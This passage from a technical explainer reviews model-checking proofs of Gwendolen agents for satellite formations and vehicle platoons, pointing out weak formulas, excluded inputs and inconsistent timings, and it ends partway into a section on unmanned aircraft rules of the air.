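If two of these histories leave the agent and its environment in exactly the same state, the same things can happen next, so the checker needs to continue from that state only once. The shopping agent, for example, had infinitely many possible runs but only four states.

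This helps less when the agent remembers a lot. For example, a robot that could search nine squares in any order might have any of 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 records of which squares are empty, and each record would be part of a different state.

Each extra yes-or-no percept doubles the number of branches at each step, so leaving out a few percepts is a very effective way to make a check finish. An engineer with a slow checker will be tempted to do this.

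### What "all possible inputs" covers

The random environment includes some inputs that may never occur. For example, the cruise-control check covers the driver braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues point out that even this input may be possible, because a faulty sensor could report both.

They call their model of the world "extremely conservative in its assumptions". It is conservative about which percepts can arrive together, but not about when they can arrive. To limit the search, they assume that actions take time but reasoning doesn't, so percepts change only when the agent acts.

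Suppose a car's agent checks that the next lane is clear, works through a few internal steps and then changes lane. On a real road, a motorcycle could draw alongside during those steps. The agent might stop believing the lane is clear and still carry out the rest of its plan. AJPF would not check this run, because nothing in the model changes until the agent acts. The real car could therefore violate a property that AJPF had proved.

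How much this matters depends on how fast the agent reasons compared with how fast the traffic around it changes. An engineer could measure the delay, or let percepts change in every reasoning cycle and accept a much larger search. Applied strictly, the rule also excludes new information that arrives while an agent is waiting without acting, such as a fault that develops halfway through a long manoeuvre.

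Restricting the range of percepts can hide other errors. One satellite check allowed thruster x to break but not thrusters y or z, so it didn't cover two failures at once. The list of inputs printed with each result shows this gap, but not whether it matters.

Leaving out some of the inputs an agent could receive can hide a bug. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes a satellite that is recovering from a broken fuel line when a message tells it to move somewhere else. Its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to go to two places at once. The researchers found this bug when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always get back on its path. If they had left out either the messages or the fault, the model checker AJPF could not have produced this combination. Rare events that seem unrelated are the easiest inputs to leave out, and tests are also unlikely to combine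 them.

### Making AJPF faster

A faster checker could handle more inputs. AJPF is slow partly because it runs on Java PathFinder's modified virtual machine, which is itself a Java program running on an ordinary virtual machine. Fisher and Dennis reported in 2015 that AJPF took minutes or hours where Spin and NuSMV, which check models of programs, took seconds.

Java PathFinder saves time in several ways. According to Fisher and Dennis, it uses partial-order reduction, a standard technique that avoids exploring different orderings of steps when the order makes no difference. It also groups unimportant Java operations together, so that the watcher advances only when something important changes, and it can treat a block of code as a single operation. Users can choose which branches it explores first, which may reveal an error sooner, but a complete proof still has to cover every branch.

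Dennis and colleagues were also investigating property-based slicing, which removes the parts of a program that can't affect the property being checked. In addition, they used AJPF to generate a model from the agent program and export it to a faster checker such as Spin, NuSMV or MCMAS, which is designed for multi-agent systems. This avoids writing the model by hand, but the export software must be correct.

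AJPF still has to run every branch of the program to build the model, and generating new states is a large part of why it is slow. Exporting should therefore save the most time when an engineer wants to check many properties of the same program. It also lets engineers check properties that AJPF can't express. For example, the probabilistic checker PRISM can calculate how often an agent fails when its sensors are unreliable. For vehicle platoons, researchers combined AJPF with Uppaal, a checker that handles timing.

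None of these techniques changes the number of input combinations that the environment can supply. To reduce that number, Dennis and colleagues suggest representing the continuous parts of the system as an abstract automaton. It could rule out sequences of percepts that the physical system can't produce, such as a car being at the speed limit one moment and stationary the next. The search would be smaller, but the automaton would be a simple model of the world, so the proof would again depend on whether that model was correct.

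## What was proved about satellites flying in formation?

Dennis and colleagues wrote the rescue robot example to illustrate their method. Their satellite program is a harder test because it came from a separate project on controlling spacecraft with agents, and its programmers did not have verification in mind when they started.

The program is for satellites in low Earth orbit, roughly 250 to 2,000 kilometres up. A satellite there orbits the Earth in about 90 minutes, and a ground station can reach it for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass overhead. If a fuel line breaks just after a pass, operators with a single ground station won't find out for over an hour. Extra ground stations or relay satellites would shorten the wait, but someone has to build and run them. The space industry has also begun to replace single large satellites with teams of small ones, which have to coordinate with each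 other as well as manage their own systems.

### Four engines

An ordinary feedback controller can keep a satellite in its orbit as long as the errors stay small. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Based Approaches to Engineering Autonomous Space Software*, point out that a failing thruster can cause a much larger error, after which the satellite may need a different controller. Engineers had tried using complex controllers that adapt themselves, but these become very hard to understand. The 2010 prototype, for a satellite in geostationary orbit, instead has an agent choose the controller.

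The later system for low Earth orbit has four parts, which Dennis and colleagues call engines:

- The **physical engine** is the feedback controller. It reads the sensors and drives the thrusters in real time.
- The **continuous engine** does calculations on request, such as planning a path to a place in the formation.
- The **abstraction engine** translates between these two and the agent.
- The **reasoning engine** is the rational agent.

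The abstraction engine and the agent are both Gwendolen programs, so one program could have done both jobs. Dennis and colleagues separated them because reasoning is slow compared with the flow of sensor data, and an agent that had to process every reading could become "clogged". The separation also made verification easier later.

### From a pressure reading to a valve

Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, x, y and z, and each thruster has two fuel lines. Suppose that the first line of thruster x ruptures. In the program that Dennis and colleagues published, this happens next:

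1. The physical engine sends a reading for thruster x, with the fuel pressures, the current and the voltage. The pressure on the outgoing line has dropped below 1.
2. The abstraction engine adds the shared belief `broken(x)`.
3. The agent picks up the belief and works out whether it can repair the thruster. Its rule is that a thruster is repairable if it is still using its first fuel line.
4. The agent tells the abstraction engine to change the line.
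5. The abstraction engine calls a function that resets the thruster's valves, records that the second line is now in use, waits for a while and removes `broken(x)`.
6. The agent records that the thruster is fixed and goes back to moving into position.

The decision in steps 3 and 4 comes from one short plan:

```
+broken(X) : {B repairable(X, with(Y)),
              ~B aborted(thruster_failure), ~B fixed(X)} <-
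      perf(Y);
```

Here `Y` stands for the repair, which is a change of fuel line, and `perf` passes it on to the abstraction engine.

In step 5, the abstraction engine removes the belief `broken(x)` after some time has passed, whether or not the pressure has recovered. If the pressure is still low, the engine adds the belief again. The thruster is now on its second line, so the agent has no repair left to try. It aborts the manoeuvre, drops its goal of holding a position, notifies the leader of the formation and switches off the thrusters.

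### Faults that the tests missed

The team built and tested the satellite system first, and verification was still future work in 2010. They ran the system in simulation with an extra agent, the "gremlin", which broke pieces of hardware at chosen points. They also ran it on model satellites in a test facility, first at the University of Southampton and later at the University of Sheffield, where they could push a satellite off course by hand and see whether it recovered. They checked the agent with AJPF only after the system worked.

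The check still turned up cases that the agent couldn't handle, mostly ones where information changed very quickly. In one, the agent had already aborted when it received a report that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired was reported broken again. The published program has an extra plan for each case. If a thruster breaks after an abort, the agent only deletes any record that the thruster is fixed. If a repaired thruster breaks again, the agent deletes that record and aborts.

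The tests missed these because a gremlin breaks only what its programmer tells it to break, so the programmer had to think of a second failure just after an abort to test for it. AJPF checks that case without anyone having to think of it, because `broken` can arrive after any action.

Model checking also exposed bugs. *Verifying autonomous systems* mentions several, including one in which a satellite tried to go to two places at once. In the published program, a satellite that has adopted one position ignores any other position until it drops the formation, which should prevent this. Neither paper explains whether that rule was added to fix the bug.

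None of this shows how many faults remained in the other three engines. Dennis and colleagues tested the whole system separately, but their paper doesn't cover the results.

### One satellite, with and without failures

The simplest check concerns a satellite that has to take the middle place in a line. Its thrusters never fail and nobody sends it messages. Dennis and colleagues make two assumptions:

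- **Planning succeeds:** whenever the agent asks for a plan to reach the middle, it eventually believes it has one.
- **Execution succeeds:** whenever the agent carries out the plan, it eventually believes it is in position.

AJPF proved that under these assumptions the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position, written ◇B maintaining(middle). The check took 10 seconds and explored 33 states. A second, equally short check dropped the assumption about planning and proved that the agent either eventually believes it is maintaining its position or never believes it has a plan.

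The agent adds the belief `maintaining` straight after telling the control system to hold the position, just as the hungry agent recorded that it had eaten. Before that, it must have received the percept that it was close to the right place. So the proof shows only that the satellite, as far as the agent can tell, got there once and was then ordered to stay. Whether it stays depends on the feedback controller. In the published code, which leaves out some housekeeping, the abstraction engine stops recalculating the distance once the satellite is close enough, so the agent would apparently still believe that it was maintaining its position if the satellite later drifted away.

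The next check allowed all three thrusters to break. AJPF needed 16,609 states and 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds to prove this, under the same two assumptions:

◇(B maintaining(middle) ∨ B broken(x) ∨ B broken(y) ∨ B broken(z))

Either the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position, or it eventually believes that a thruster is broken. (The journal version omits the formula's outer brackets, so read strictly, it requires a thruster to be broken from the start.) This was the most computationally demanding check, but the result is rather weak, because an agent that noticed a broken thruster and never did anything about it would pass.

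### The strongest result

To show that the satellite recovers, Dennis and colleagues added two assumptions about a thruster T:

- **Changing the line succeeds:** □(A perf(change_line(T)) → ◇¬B broken(T)). After the agent changes a fuel line, it eventually stops believing that the thruster is broken.
- **No irreparable breaks:** □(B broken(T) → □¬B aborted(thruster_failure)). Once the agent believes that the thruster is broken, it never believes that it has aborted because of a thruster failure.

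With both assumptions made for thruster x, AJPF again proved ◇B maintaining(middle), this time for a satellite whose x thruster can fail but whose y and z thrusters cannot. The proof took 2,890 states and 7 minutes 19 seconds. A later run, reported in the journal version, took 2,754 states and 9 minutes 4 seconds.

Judging by the formula alone, I think the assumption about irreparable breaks is a bigger problem than the missing thrusters, because that assumption isn't really about the thruster.

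The agent itself adds the belief `aborted` when it gives up, so the assumption excludes from the check every run in which the agent detects a broken thruster and later gives up.

AJPF would still prove the property if a programmer deleted the repair plan and made the agent abort whenever a thruster broke. Every run with a break would violate the assumption, so it couldn't be a counterexample, and every run without a break would end in the right position as before. A more informative proof would assume something about the hardware, such as that thruster x breaks at most once, and show that the agent then reaches its position without aborting.

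*Verifying autonomous systems* reports a related result for a satellite that has to stay on a path and may have a fault it can't fix:

◇(□B on_path ∨ B informed(ground, problem))

Eventually, the agent either believes, and keeps believing, that it is on the path, or believes that it has told ground control about a problem. This seems a sensible requirement for a damaged satellite, and it allows for failure. But it is easy to satisfy, because an agent that reported a problem as soon as it was switched on would pass.

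### A leader and four satellites

Dennis and colleagues then added a leader, an agent with no spacecraft of its own, which assigns four satellites to places in a line or square formation. A line seems to have three places (left, middle and right), which leaves one satellite spare. The leader has no sensors, so its only inputs are messages from the satellites.

The leader and a follower were checked separately. The check of the leader assumed that every satellite responds, meaning that once the leader believes it has told a satellite to take a place, it eventually believes the satellite has reported holding that place. The check of the follower reused the assumptions about planning and execution. The table gives the figures from the preprint.

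| Agent | What AJPF proved, in words | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | It eventually believes that the satellites are in a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader | It never believes that it has given one satellite two places | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Leader | It never believes that it has given two satellites the same place | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Follower | It eventually believes that it has told the leader it is holding its place | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
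| Follower | It sends that message only if it believes it is holding its assigned place | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| Leader, changing formation | It eventually believes that the satellites are in a square | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
| Leader, changing formation | Whenever it believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The follower's results support the assumption about the leader's messages if those messages arrive. The results cover only a follower that knows from the start that it has the middle position. The environment could tell it to drop the formation but never sent it a different position.

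The number of states is a poor guide to how long a check takes. AJPF processed about 3.5 states a second for the satellite with three fallible thrusters, but fewer than one a second in the last check in the table. Dennis and colleagues explain that some states take much longer to generate, especially when the agent has to derive many beliefs from rules. The leader derives many beliefs this way, for example to work out whether every place in the formation is full.

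The changes of formation in the last two rows are also less demanding than they sound, because the leader starts with a square and moves to a line once the square is complete. The full program can switch from a square to a line when a satellite drops out, which is probably the leader's most important decision, but none of these checks covers it. To save time, Dennis and colleagues left thruster failures out of all the checks with several agents, so the leader never received a message that a satellite had aborted.

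### A formula that allows two places

The second row of the table depends on a formula, number 24 in the preprint, that doesn't match its description. The description is that the leader never believes it has assigned satellite 1 to two positions at the same time. The printed formula is:

□B position(ag1, left) → ¬(B position(ag1, middle) ∧ B position(ag1, right))

Take □ to cover the whole formula, as Dennis and colleagues presumably intended. It then means that whenever the leader believes satellite 1 is on the left, it doesn't believe that the satellite is *both* in the middle and on the right. A leader that put satellite 1 on the left and in the middle would satisfy this. Changing "and" (∧) to "or" (∨) inside the brackets helps, but isn't quite enough:

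| Places the leader believes it has given satellite 1 | Should the check pass? | Printed formula | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | yes | passes | passes |
| Left and middle | no | **passes** | fails |
| Left and right | no | **passes** | fails |
| Middle and right | no | **passes** | **passes** |
| All three | no | fails | fails |

The version with "or" still misses the fourth row because it applies only when the satellite is on the left. A formula that matches the description has to exclude all three pairs. Writing L, M and R for the leader's beliefs that satellite 1 is on the left, in the middle and on the right, it is:

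□¬((L ∧ M) ∨ (L ∧ R) ∨ (M ∧ R))

As printed, the formula is even weaker, because the □ covers only the part before the arrow. It therefore restricts only a leader that believes throughout the run that satellite 1 is on the left. A leader that has not yet assigned any places when the run starts lacks that belief at first, so it would satisfy the formula whatever it did afterwards.

The journal version has the same formula and description, although Dennis and colleagues ran the check again for it and report 2,751 states instead of 1,563. The mistake in the formula may be only a printing error, since the next formula in both versions, about two satellites in the same place, uses "or" correctly. AJPF may have checked a better version of formula 24 than the one printed, but the number of states doesn't show which version it checked.

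The leader itself probably assigns places correctly, because its plan for doing so applies only when the satellite has no place yet and the place has no satellite. This conclusion comes from reading the plan, and the printed proof adds almost no support for it.

AJPF can't detect a mistake like this because it has no access to the English description. An engineer could detect it by deliberately making the leader give satellite 1 both the left and the middle place, then running the check again. If AJPF still reports success, the formula is wrong. Replacing the repair plan with an immediate abort would expose the assumption about irreparable breaks in the same way.

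### What nobody checked

None of the checks covers corrupted messages or malicious senders, and none of the published properties concerns collisions. The closest is the leader's rule against giving two satellites the same place, but satellites heading for different places can still collide on the way. The continuous engine has to prevent this because it plans the routes, so collision avoidance has to be verified there.

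Spacecraft have since flown in formation with considerable autonomy. NASA launched four small Starling satellites in 2023 to test how satellites can navigate and coordinate as a group in low Earth orbit. In 2024 the European Space Agency launched Proba-3, a pair of spacecraft that line up so precisely that one can block the Sun for the other's telescope. There seems to be no public evidence that either mission used a model-checked rational agent, though space agencies don't publish everything about how they verify flight software. The agent that Dennis and colleagues verified ran in simulation and on model satellites on the ground.

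## What was proved about vehicles joining and leaving a platoon?

The satellite requirements set no deadlines, but a gap in motorway traffic must open within seconds for a lorry to move into it, and must stay open until the lorry is fully in.

A platoon is a line of road vehicles travelling close together. A professional driver drives the first one, and the rest follow automatically, using their own sensors and radio messages from the other vehicles. The short gaps save road space, and the slipstream reduces the fuel used by the vehicles behind. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) wrote a Gwendolen agent that decides when a vehicle may join or leave, and checked it with two tools. The journal version (2017), which has the same title, changed some of the details and the resources needed for checking.

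### Joining and leaving, message by message

The preprint gives the distances for each step of joining. Here X is the vehicle that will end up behind the new one.

1. The joining vehicle sends the leader a request that includes the position it wants.
2. If the platoon isn't full, the leader tells X to drop back. X reports when it has opened a gap of about 17 metres. (If the vehicle wants to join at the rear, this step isn't needed.)
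3. The leader sends the joining vehicle its agreement.
4. A human driver steers the vehicle into the platoon's lane.
5. The vehicle switches on its automatic speed control and approaches the vehicle in front.
6. When it is less than 20 metres away, it switches on its automatic steering and tells the leader that it has joined.
7. The leader tells X to close up to the normal distance of about 5 metres. When X has done so, the leader confirms that the vehicle is a member.

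A vehicle that has just entered a 17-metre gap is already within 20 metres of the one in front, so step 5 matters mainly for joining at the rear. When a vehicle is already close enough, the agent uses a separate plan that switches on both controllers together. The gap is short for lorries, for which platoons are supposed to be especially useful. If 17 metres is the clear distance between bumpers, an articulated lorry of 16.5 metres, the usual European limit, would have half a metre to spare. The journal version leaves out all the distances.

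To leave, a member asks the leader for permission, increases its distance from the vehicle in front, switches its speed and steering to manual, changes lane and reports that it has left. In the version that Kamali and colleagues verified, the leader gives permission only after the member has increased this distance.

The leader handles one request at a time. Suppose one vehicle drops back to leave, while the vehicle behind it drops back to let another in. If the first vehicle left too early, the two parts of the platoon could be very far apart, or the rear part might close the gap while the new vehicle was moving into it.

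### Checking the agent's code

AJPF checked the follower's program, the same code that controls the vehicles in simulation. The first requirement was that a vehicle never starts changing lane before it has the leader's agreement. With shortened names, and with W for "unless", the formula is:

□(G joined → (¬A change_lane W B agreed))

Kamali and colleagues also give a shorter version, and they write most of their other requirements in the same form:

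□(G joined ∧ ¬B agreed) → □¬A change_lane

If the agent wants to join a platoon and never believes that it has an agreement, it never changes lane. This property doesn't require the agreement to come before the lane change. A run where the vehicle changes lane first and receives the agreement ten seconds later still satisfies it, because the agent does eventually believe that it has an agreement.

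AJPF could still detect such an agent if, in some runs, the environment never sends the agreement. The agent can't know in advance whether the agreement will come, so it would also change lane in a run where it never does, which would violate the formula. But if every join request gets an agreement, as in the simplified communication model that Kamali and colleagues describe, no run meets the condition and the formula is vacuously true. The longer formula is safer because it checks the order in every run.

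They report proving several more requirements in the short form. A vehicle doesn't switch on automatic speed control if it never believes that it has changed lane, and it doesn't switch on automatic steering if it never believes that it is close enough to the vehicle in front. They also proved that if the leader eventually agrees to the agent's request, and the vehicle isn't in the correct lane yet, the agent eventually starts the lane change.

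For leaving, they proved that an agent never switches its speed control to manual if it never receives permission to leave. Their written requirement makes an exception for emergencies, but the formula doesn't. If the leader didn't answer during an emergency, an agent that satisfies the formula would keep its speed control automatic, and the driver would have to override it.

These checks didn't cover every combination of inputs. Kamali and colleagues found that feeding the agent random percepts and messages made the search infeasible, so they supplied only inputs they expected from a working vehicle and radio link. They acknowledge that the result doesn't cover "completely unanticipated input". The preprint gives a verification time of around 12 hours. The journal version gives around 20 minutes in the main text, but its conclusion still gives 12 hours for some properties.

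In an early version, the restricted environment always sent the percept confirming a lane change after the agent requested one. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, but AJPF didn't detect this because no lane change ever failed. Kamali and colleagues found the gap through simulation after verification had missed it, the reverse of what happened with the satellites. They then corrected both the environment and the agent.

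### Adding clocks with Uppaal

AJPF can't measure time and is too slow to check several agents together, so Kamali and colleagues used Uppaal for questions about the whole platoon. Uppaal checks timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks attached. For example, a vehicle might enter the state "opening a gap" with its clock at zero and have to leave between 5 and 15 seconds later. Uppaal handles whole ranges of clock values together, so it covers every duration between those limits.

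The agent's code is too detailed for this model, so a small automaton replaces it. The automaton keeps the agent's messages, commands and inputs and leaves out its beliefs, goals and reasoning. The platoon then has these parts for two vehicles:

| Part | Full version | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle control and surroundings | V₁, V₂ (with clocks) | V₁′, V₂′ (without clocks) |
| Agent | A₁, A₂ (with beliefs and goals) | A₁′, A₂′ (inputs and outputs only) |
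| Communication | C (with clocks) | C′ (without clocks) |

The symbol ∥ means that parts run side by side and exchange signals, and ⊨ means that a system satisfies a formula. Let φₐ be a requirement about an agent's beliefs, goals and actions, and φₜ a requirement about timing. The theorem is that if

- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ,
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ, and
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ,

then the full system V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂ satisfies both φₐ and φₜ. AJPF checks the first two conditions, and Uppaal checks the third.

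What AJPF proves with the clocks removed from a vehicle or the radio link still holds when they are put back, because removing them can only add behaviour. For instance, a message that had to arrive within 3 seconds may now arrive at any time. Each agent's requirement concerns only its own beliefs and actions, so it still holds when the other vehicle is added. For the timing requirement, the simplified agents can replace the real ones because they send and receive the same signals and reasoning takes no time.

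This restricts what an engineer can require. Kamali and colleagues allow "the vehicle finishes within 5 seconds, and the agent believes that it has started". They exclude "within 5 seconds, the agent believes that it has started" because neither tool could check it. The excluded kind of requirement may matter most for a vehicle that has to notice a problem quickly.

The theorem also assumes that V and C describe the real vehicle and radio link. Removing the clocks from an automaton gives an over-approximation of it, but doesn't add failed lane changes if the automaton had none. The early version missed the fault for this reason.

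### Does the small automaton match the code?

The simplified agent has to produce every sequence of signals that the real one can. For the preprint, Kamali and colleagues built the simplified agent by hand, wrote formulas describing its behaviour, and used AJPF to check that the real agent's code satisfied them. This catches some mismatches, but only in behaviour the formulas describe.

The journal version adds an algorithm that extracts most of the automaton from the code. AJPF first generated 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions. The algorithm deleted the agent's internal beliefs and intentions, then removed the 650 states this left empty. Merging duplicates reduced the total to 174 states, and further merging reduced it to 34.

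The paper doesn't prove that all this merging is safe. Merging two states is safe if exactly the same things can happen after both. But one of the later steps merges states that lead to states with the same visible signals, even if what can happen afterwards differs. Suppose two states both lead to "request sent", but an agreement can follow only in the first case and a refusal only in the second. Merging them could lose the refusal.

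Kamali and colleagues then built the final automaton, with 29 states, by hand from the algorithm's output. AJPF records a state only at the end of each reasoning cycle, so a single state can contain both a new belief and an action. They had to split these into separate steps for Uppaal and add the timing. Their theorem therefore applies to the actual code only if this manual translation is correct.

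### What Uppaal proved, and how long joining takes

The timed model contained a leader and three other vehicles. Uppaal checked each property in under 3 seconds, largely because the leader handles one request at a time and the vehicles' actions can overlap in only a few ways. A longer platoon would need its own check, although adding vehicles to the model is easy.

Uppaal proved that when a vehicle asks to join a platoon in front of vehicle X, X always opens a gap. It also proved that the joining vehicle receives an agreement only after X has opened the gap, and that X has closed the gap by the time joining is complete. In these checks a lane change could fail, but opening a gap and approaching the vehicle in front always succeeded on time.

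The last two properties put limits on the total time. Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and leaving takes between 30 and 50. These limits don't match the durations that Kamali and colleagues give for the separate steps:

| Step | Stated duration | Duration that would fit the limits |
|---|---|---|
| X opens the gap | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
| The driver changes lane | 15–25 s | 15–25 s |
| The vehicle approaches the one in front | 5–15 s | 5–15 s |
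| X closes the gap | 5–15 s | 15–25 s |
| **Joining, all four steps** | **30–70 s** | **50–90 s** |
| **Leaving, one gap and one lane change** | **20–40 s** | **30–50 s** |

With the stated durations, a vehicle could join in 30 seconds, and Uppaal should have reported this as a violation of the 50-second minimum. The journal version repeats both the durations and the limits without explaining the discrepancy. Both limits fit if opening or closing a gap takes 20 ± 5 seconds instead of the stated 10 ± 5, so the model probably used the longer figure. Kamali and colleagues published the model, so a reader could check this.

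An engineer who relied on the stated durations might expect every vehicle to have joined within 70 seconds, but the proof allows 90.

### What happens when a message is lost

The timed model has no lost messages. Kamali and colleagues justify this by saying that a platoon dissolves if its communication becomes unreliable, which stops any joining or leaving. But the agent they verified has no procedure for dissolving the platoon, or for keeping it safe during a delay from which it could recover. When they added these two procedures, the search grew so much that AJPF couldn't verify any property.

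So the argument for leaving out communication failures depends on code that wasn't in the verified program.

After sending an agreement, the leader waits a limited time for the new vehicle to report that it has joined. If no report arrives, the leader concludes that the lane change failed and tells the vehicle behind the gap to close it. This is safe in the model, where a missing report always means that the new vehicle isn't there. On a road, the new vehicle could be in the gap but its report could be lost. The distance controller of the vehicle behind should then detect it and stay back, but neither AJPF nor Uppaal checked this case.

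The team also tried the code on three Jaguar rovers. In the demonstration, Verifiable Autonomy's *Real Hardware Testing of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2017), a rover controlled by the agent joined a platoon of a leader and one follower. It joined at the back, so the test apparently didn't include opening a gap in the middle.

### Who may use which piece of road

The 2016 and 2017 checks left the safety of the lane change itself to the driver. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added a controller that checks whether there is room. It uses two ideas from earlier work by Linker and others:

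- A vehicle's **reservation** is the road it needs in order to be safe: the space it occupies, plus the distance it needs to stop.
- A vehicle's **claim** is the space it would like to move into. It works like a turn signal.

When the agent asks for a lane change, the new controller claims space in the next lane. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, the controller waits. If the overlap remains when the waiting time runs out, the manoeuvre fails. Otherwise the claim becomes a reservation, and the vehicle holds space in both lanes until it has finished moving.

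Suppose a car is about to enter a gap while a motorcycle approaches in the same lane. If the car's claim overlaps the motorcycle's reservation, the car has to wait, even though the two vehicles aren't touching. This rule is stricter than avoiding collisions because the reservation includes braking distance.

Kamali, Linker and Fisher wanted to reuse as many of the old results as possible:

| Result | What they did in 2018 |
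|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | Kept the AJPF results without running the checks again |
| Timing | Ran new checks in Uppaal, with a leader and four other vehicles |
| No two reservations overlap | Reused a general proof made with the theorem prover Isabelle, and showed that the new controller meets its conditions |

They kept the AJPF results because the new controller exchanges signals with the agent in the same order as before. But they describe the agent code as "unchanged" in one place and as reused "with only minor changes" in another. If the code did change, the old proof is about a different program. Running AJPF again would have checked the current code, and seems worth doing whether it takes 20 minutes or 12 hours.

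Uppaal confirmed that the enlarged system can't get stuck, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the time limits haven't changed. The limits stayed the same by design, because time spent waiting for space counts toward the time already allowed for the lane change.

The Isabelle result covers more than a few vehicles, but it depends on two assumptions about all of them, including those outside the platoon. Each vehicle must keep its distance from the vehicles in front and behind, and never turn a claim into a reservation while it overlaps another vehicle's. A driver who cuts into the platoon without looking breaks the second assumption, however well the platoon members behave.

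### Merging and splitting whole platoons

Two decades earlier, engineers in the California PATH project, which developed automated highways, had designed protocols for joining whole platoons. Hsu, Eskafi, Sachs and Varaiya described them in 1994. A vehicle on its own counts as a platoon of one. To merge, the leader of the rear platoon sends a request to the leader of the front one. The front leader agrees if it isn't busy and the combined platoon wouldn't be too long. The rear platoon then catches up, and its leader becomes a follower. To split, a follower becomes the leader of the vehicles behind it, and they drop back together.

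A vehicle may change lane only as a platoon of one, so a vehicle in the middle has to split from the vehicles in front and behind before it can leave. The procedure in Kamali's agent is quicker, because the vehicle only opens a gap in front of itself and moves sideways, but the lane change happens next to a moving platoon.

Merging also creates a risk of collision that an agent's beliefs don't capture. If the front platoon brakes hard while the rear one is far behind, the rear one has room to stop. If they are almost touching, they may collide, but there is little time for a large difference in speed to build up. A collision can be much more severe at the distances in between, which a merging platoon has to pass through.

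In 1997, Dolginova and Lynch studied the merging of two platoons using a hybrid model. According to Kamali and colleagues, they gave conditions on the controllers which guarantee that the platoons never collide above a set relative speed, though gentler collisions remain possible. The result complements the agent proofs because it covers speeds and distances but little of the coordination, while the agent proofs do the opposite.

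Later control methods don't need the vehicles to merge in a fixed order. In a simulation for *C2TE* (2025), two of eight vehicles broke down after 2.5 seconds and the other six still formed a platoon. In another, three broke down and five formed a platoon. A Gwendolen agent that waits for one particular vehicle to open a gap would need extra plans to recover from such breakdowns, and AJPF would have to check each new plan in combination with the others.

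### Delay, missing data and dishonest members

Recent work covers several of the conditions that the agent proofs leave out, mostly by analysing controllers or looking for suspicious messages.

Road conditions have become easier to include. In *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026) model engine torque, wheel slip and surfaces from dry asphalt to ice in Uppaal. An exhaustive search of such a detailed model is impractical, so they use statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations and estimates the probability that a property holds. They assume that messages arrive instantly and intact, but designed the model so that others could add delays and losses.

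A short communication delay may do little harm. In *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026), a leader and nine followers turned through 90 degrees in simulation, and a delay of 0.1 seconds had no noticeable effect on their steering errors. The platoon's normal speed was 10 metres per second (36 km/h), so the result doesn't show what would happen at motorway speeds.

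Losing several messages in a row is harder to deal with. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) simulates how the vehicles move under a given sequence of lost packets, with a guaranteed limit on the simulation's error. An engineer can therefore trust the result for that sequence, but has to choose which sequences to try. Model checking could instead try every sequence of losses if the model of the vehicles were simple enough.

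*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) combines statements about position and time in one logic. Its accompanying code checks that a vehicle can join a platoon safely, for a chosen number of vehicles, length of road and duration. Like the Uppaal proofs, this check covers a model, not the program that would run in a vehicle.

Dishonest members pose a different problem from lost messages because their messages arrive on time and look normal. The controller in *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tolerates false data on every link between vehicles. Its estimation error depends on how fast the false values change, not how large they become, so the method needs a limit on their rate of change.

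*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) simulates two five-vehicle platoons that must agree on a common speed before merging, while three malicious vehicles keep sending the same false value. The honest vehicles gradually learn which vehicles to trust. If they start using each other's data too soon, they may accept many false values, but waiting too long delays the merge. Kamali's agent doesn't face this trade-off, because it believes the leader's agreement as soon as it arrives.

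Other researchers try to detect the sender of false data. Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionGuard*, used a transformer, a type of neural network, to recognise misbehaviour in platoons, and Kalogiannis, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Attention in Motion*, developed the approach further. Detection takes time, though. In *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO* (2025), a simulated attacker sent false data to the eighth vehicle, and the algorithm raised the alarm within 8 seconds. At 50 km/h, a platoon can travel about 110 metres in that time.

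In *Physics joins AI*, Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues (2026) combine a learned detector with a check that each message is physically plausible, and they propose a simple protocol for safely dissolving a platoon when misbehaviour is suspected. An agent could treat an alarm as a percept and respond by following the protocol. But AJPF failed when Kamali and colleagues tried to add a procedure for dissolving the platoon, so verifying such an agent would first require a smaller program or a faster checker.

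## Can an unmanned aircraft's decisions be checked against the rules of the air?

Kamali and colleagues had to write their own requirements for joining a platoon, but aviation already has a written standard, the rules of the air, which every pilot must follow.

Certifiers of manned aircraft can assume a qualified pilot, but an unmanned aircraft may have nobody in control, for instance after it loses its radio link. Its manufacturer therefore has to show that the software is an adequate substitute for a pilot. Under British guidance from 2010, an unmanned aircraft should be no less safe than a manned one, behave in an equivalent way, and be "transparent" to air traffic control and other pilots. *Verifying autonomous systems* summarizes this as "human equivalent" or better.

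Human equivalence is hard to specify, but the rules of the air describe part of what a competent pilot does. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) translated three of these rules into logic and checked a Gwendolen agent against them. The British rules were about 15,000 words long at the time. The researchers looked for clear rules that didn't mention specific heights or distances, and deliberately included two that could conflict. Britain has since replaced those regulations, but two aircraft approaching each other head-on must still turn right.

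### Three rules in logic

| Rule, in short | Formula for AJPF |
|---|---|
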